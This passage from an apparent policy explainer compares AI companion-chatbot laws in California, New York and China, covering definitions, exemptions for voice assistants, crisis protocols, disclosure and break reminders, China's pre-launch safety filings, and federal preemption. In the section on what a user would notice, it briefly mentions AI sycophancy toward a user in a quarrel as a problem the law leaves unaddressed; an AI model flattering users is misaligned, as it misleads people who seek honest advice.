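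The law covers an assistant that loses the exemption only if it also meets the main definition, which requires that a system give human-like, adaptive answers and be *capable* of meeting social needs. The company's intentions don't matter. The law also exempts bots used only for productivity and technical help, but a general assistant that people also talk to about their families would probably not qualify.

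Lawyers disagree about what the law covers. The American law firm ZwillGen thinks the exemptions are narrow and that the law covers any system able to meet a user's social or emotional needs. Bass, Berry & Sims, another law firm, tells clients that digital assistants on stand-alone devices aren't covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products, partly because it is unclear when repeated conversations count as "sustained". ZwillGen's reading fits the wording better, since Bass, Berry & Sims leaves out the conditions attached to the speaker clause.

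Even if the law does cover Helen's assistant, she would notice very little. She would get no notice that Alexa is AI, because no reasonable person thinks it is human, and no reminder to take a break, because she is an adult. She would gain only the crisis protocol, which matters a great deal if she is suicidal but doesn't help if she is just furious with Ruth. The law doesn't address sycophancy or bad advice about a quarrel.

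New York's law would be more noticeable. New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) allows the notice to be spoken or written, so a smart speaker can give it aloud. Because the notice comes at the start, it would reach people who talk for ten minutes each night. New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for responding to suicidal talk.

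But New York defines a companion more narrowly than California does. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems that remember past sessions to personalize the conversation, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, but has no special clause for speakers. An assistant that remembers Helen's quarrel and discusses it whenever she brings it up, but never asks how she is feeling unless she raises it, could fall outside the law. Asking a thoughtful follow-up question about Ruth might bring the assistant under the law, which gives a cautious company a reason to remove the question.

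Crisis referral also works differently when an assistant speaks. A helpline number read aloud is easier to forget than one that stays on a screen, and other people in the room can easily overhear it. Neither law's text addresses these problems.

From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish the data. These figures will show how often the safeguard was used, but not how many people called the helpline or whether the call helped.

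### China

China's rules came later and require more of companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies adopted them on April 10, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that they took effect on July 15. Duball writes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that they cover "emotional interaction services" and hold providers liable if they don't comply.

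Providers must assess a service's safety and file a report with the provincial authorities before launch. They must do so again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The pre-launch requirement is the main difference from the American laws, which let companies release a product first and hold them responsible for it later.

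An earlier draft, summarized by Mayer Brown (2026), would also have required a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use, reminders when a provider saw signs of excessive use, and an easy way to leave. It would have banned services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. A rule triggered by signs of excessive use makes more sense than one triggered by time alone, if companies can recognize those signs. But to look for them, a provider has to monitor how people talk about their feelings.

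The final rules are narrower than the draft. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that they exclude customer service bots and productivity tools and apply only to sustained emotional interaction. They probably wouldn't cover a speaker that people use for music and the weather. They seem much more likely to cover an assistant that talks with someone at length every evening about their marriage, even if the company sells it as a household helper.

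### Should the rules cover every assistant?

Laws written for companion apps can fail to cover the products people actually confide in. Helen wanted help wording a text and hadn't installed an app to find a friend. If regulators look only at how a company markets a product, they will overlook conversations like hers, and a company could avoid its duties by calling a companion an assistant.

A law can also be too broad. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned in 2025 that SB 243's definition could capture website chatbots and virtual assistants with harmless purposes. Few people want to hear an AI notice every time they ask for a recipe, and people tend to stop listening to warnings they hear constantly.

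Basing each duty on what happens in the conversation would answer much of both objections. Any assistant that can understand "I want to die" should respond properly, whether it was sold for companionship or for setting kitchen timers, and this would not affect someone asking for recipes. Lawmakers could require notices and breaks only for people who repeatedly return for comfort. California's speaker clause already moves in this direction, since it depends on what a device does as well as what it is.

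Both states considered going further in 2026. A New York bill would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors. In California, Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, proposed another chatbot bill, *SB 300*. Its committee analysis notes that people use companion chatbots by voice as well as text.

The federal government, by contrast, has tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some funding from states with burdensome ones. The law firm Nelson Mullins points out that an executive order can't override state law as an act of Congress can, so companies must still comply with both states' laws unless a court blocks them.
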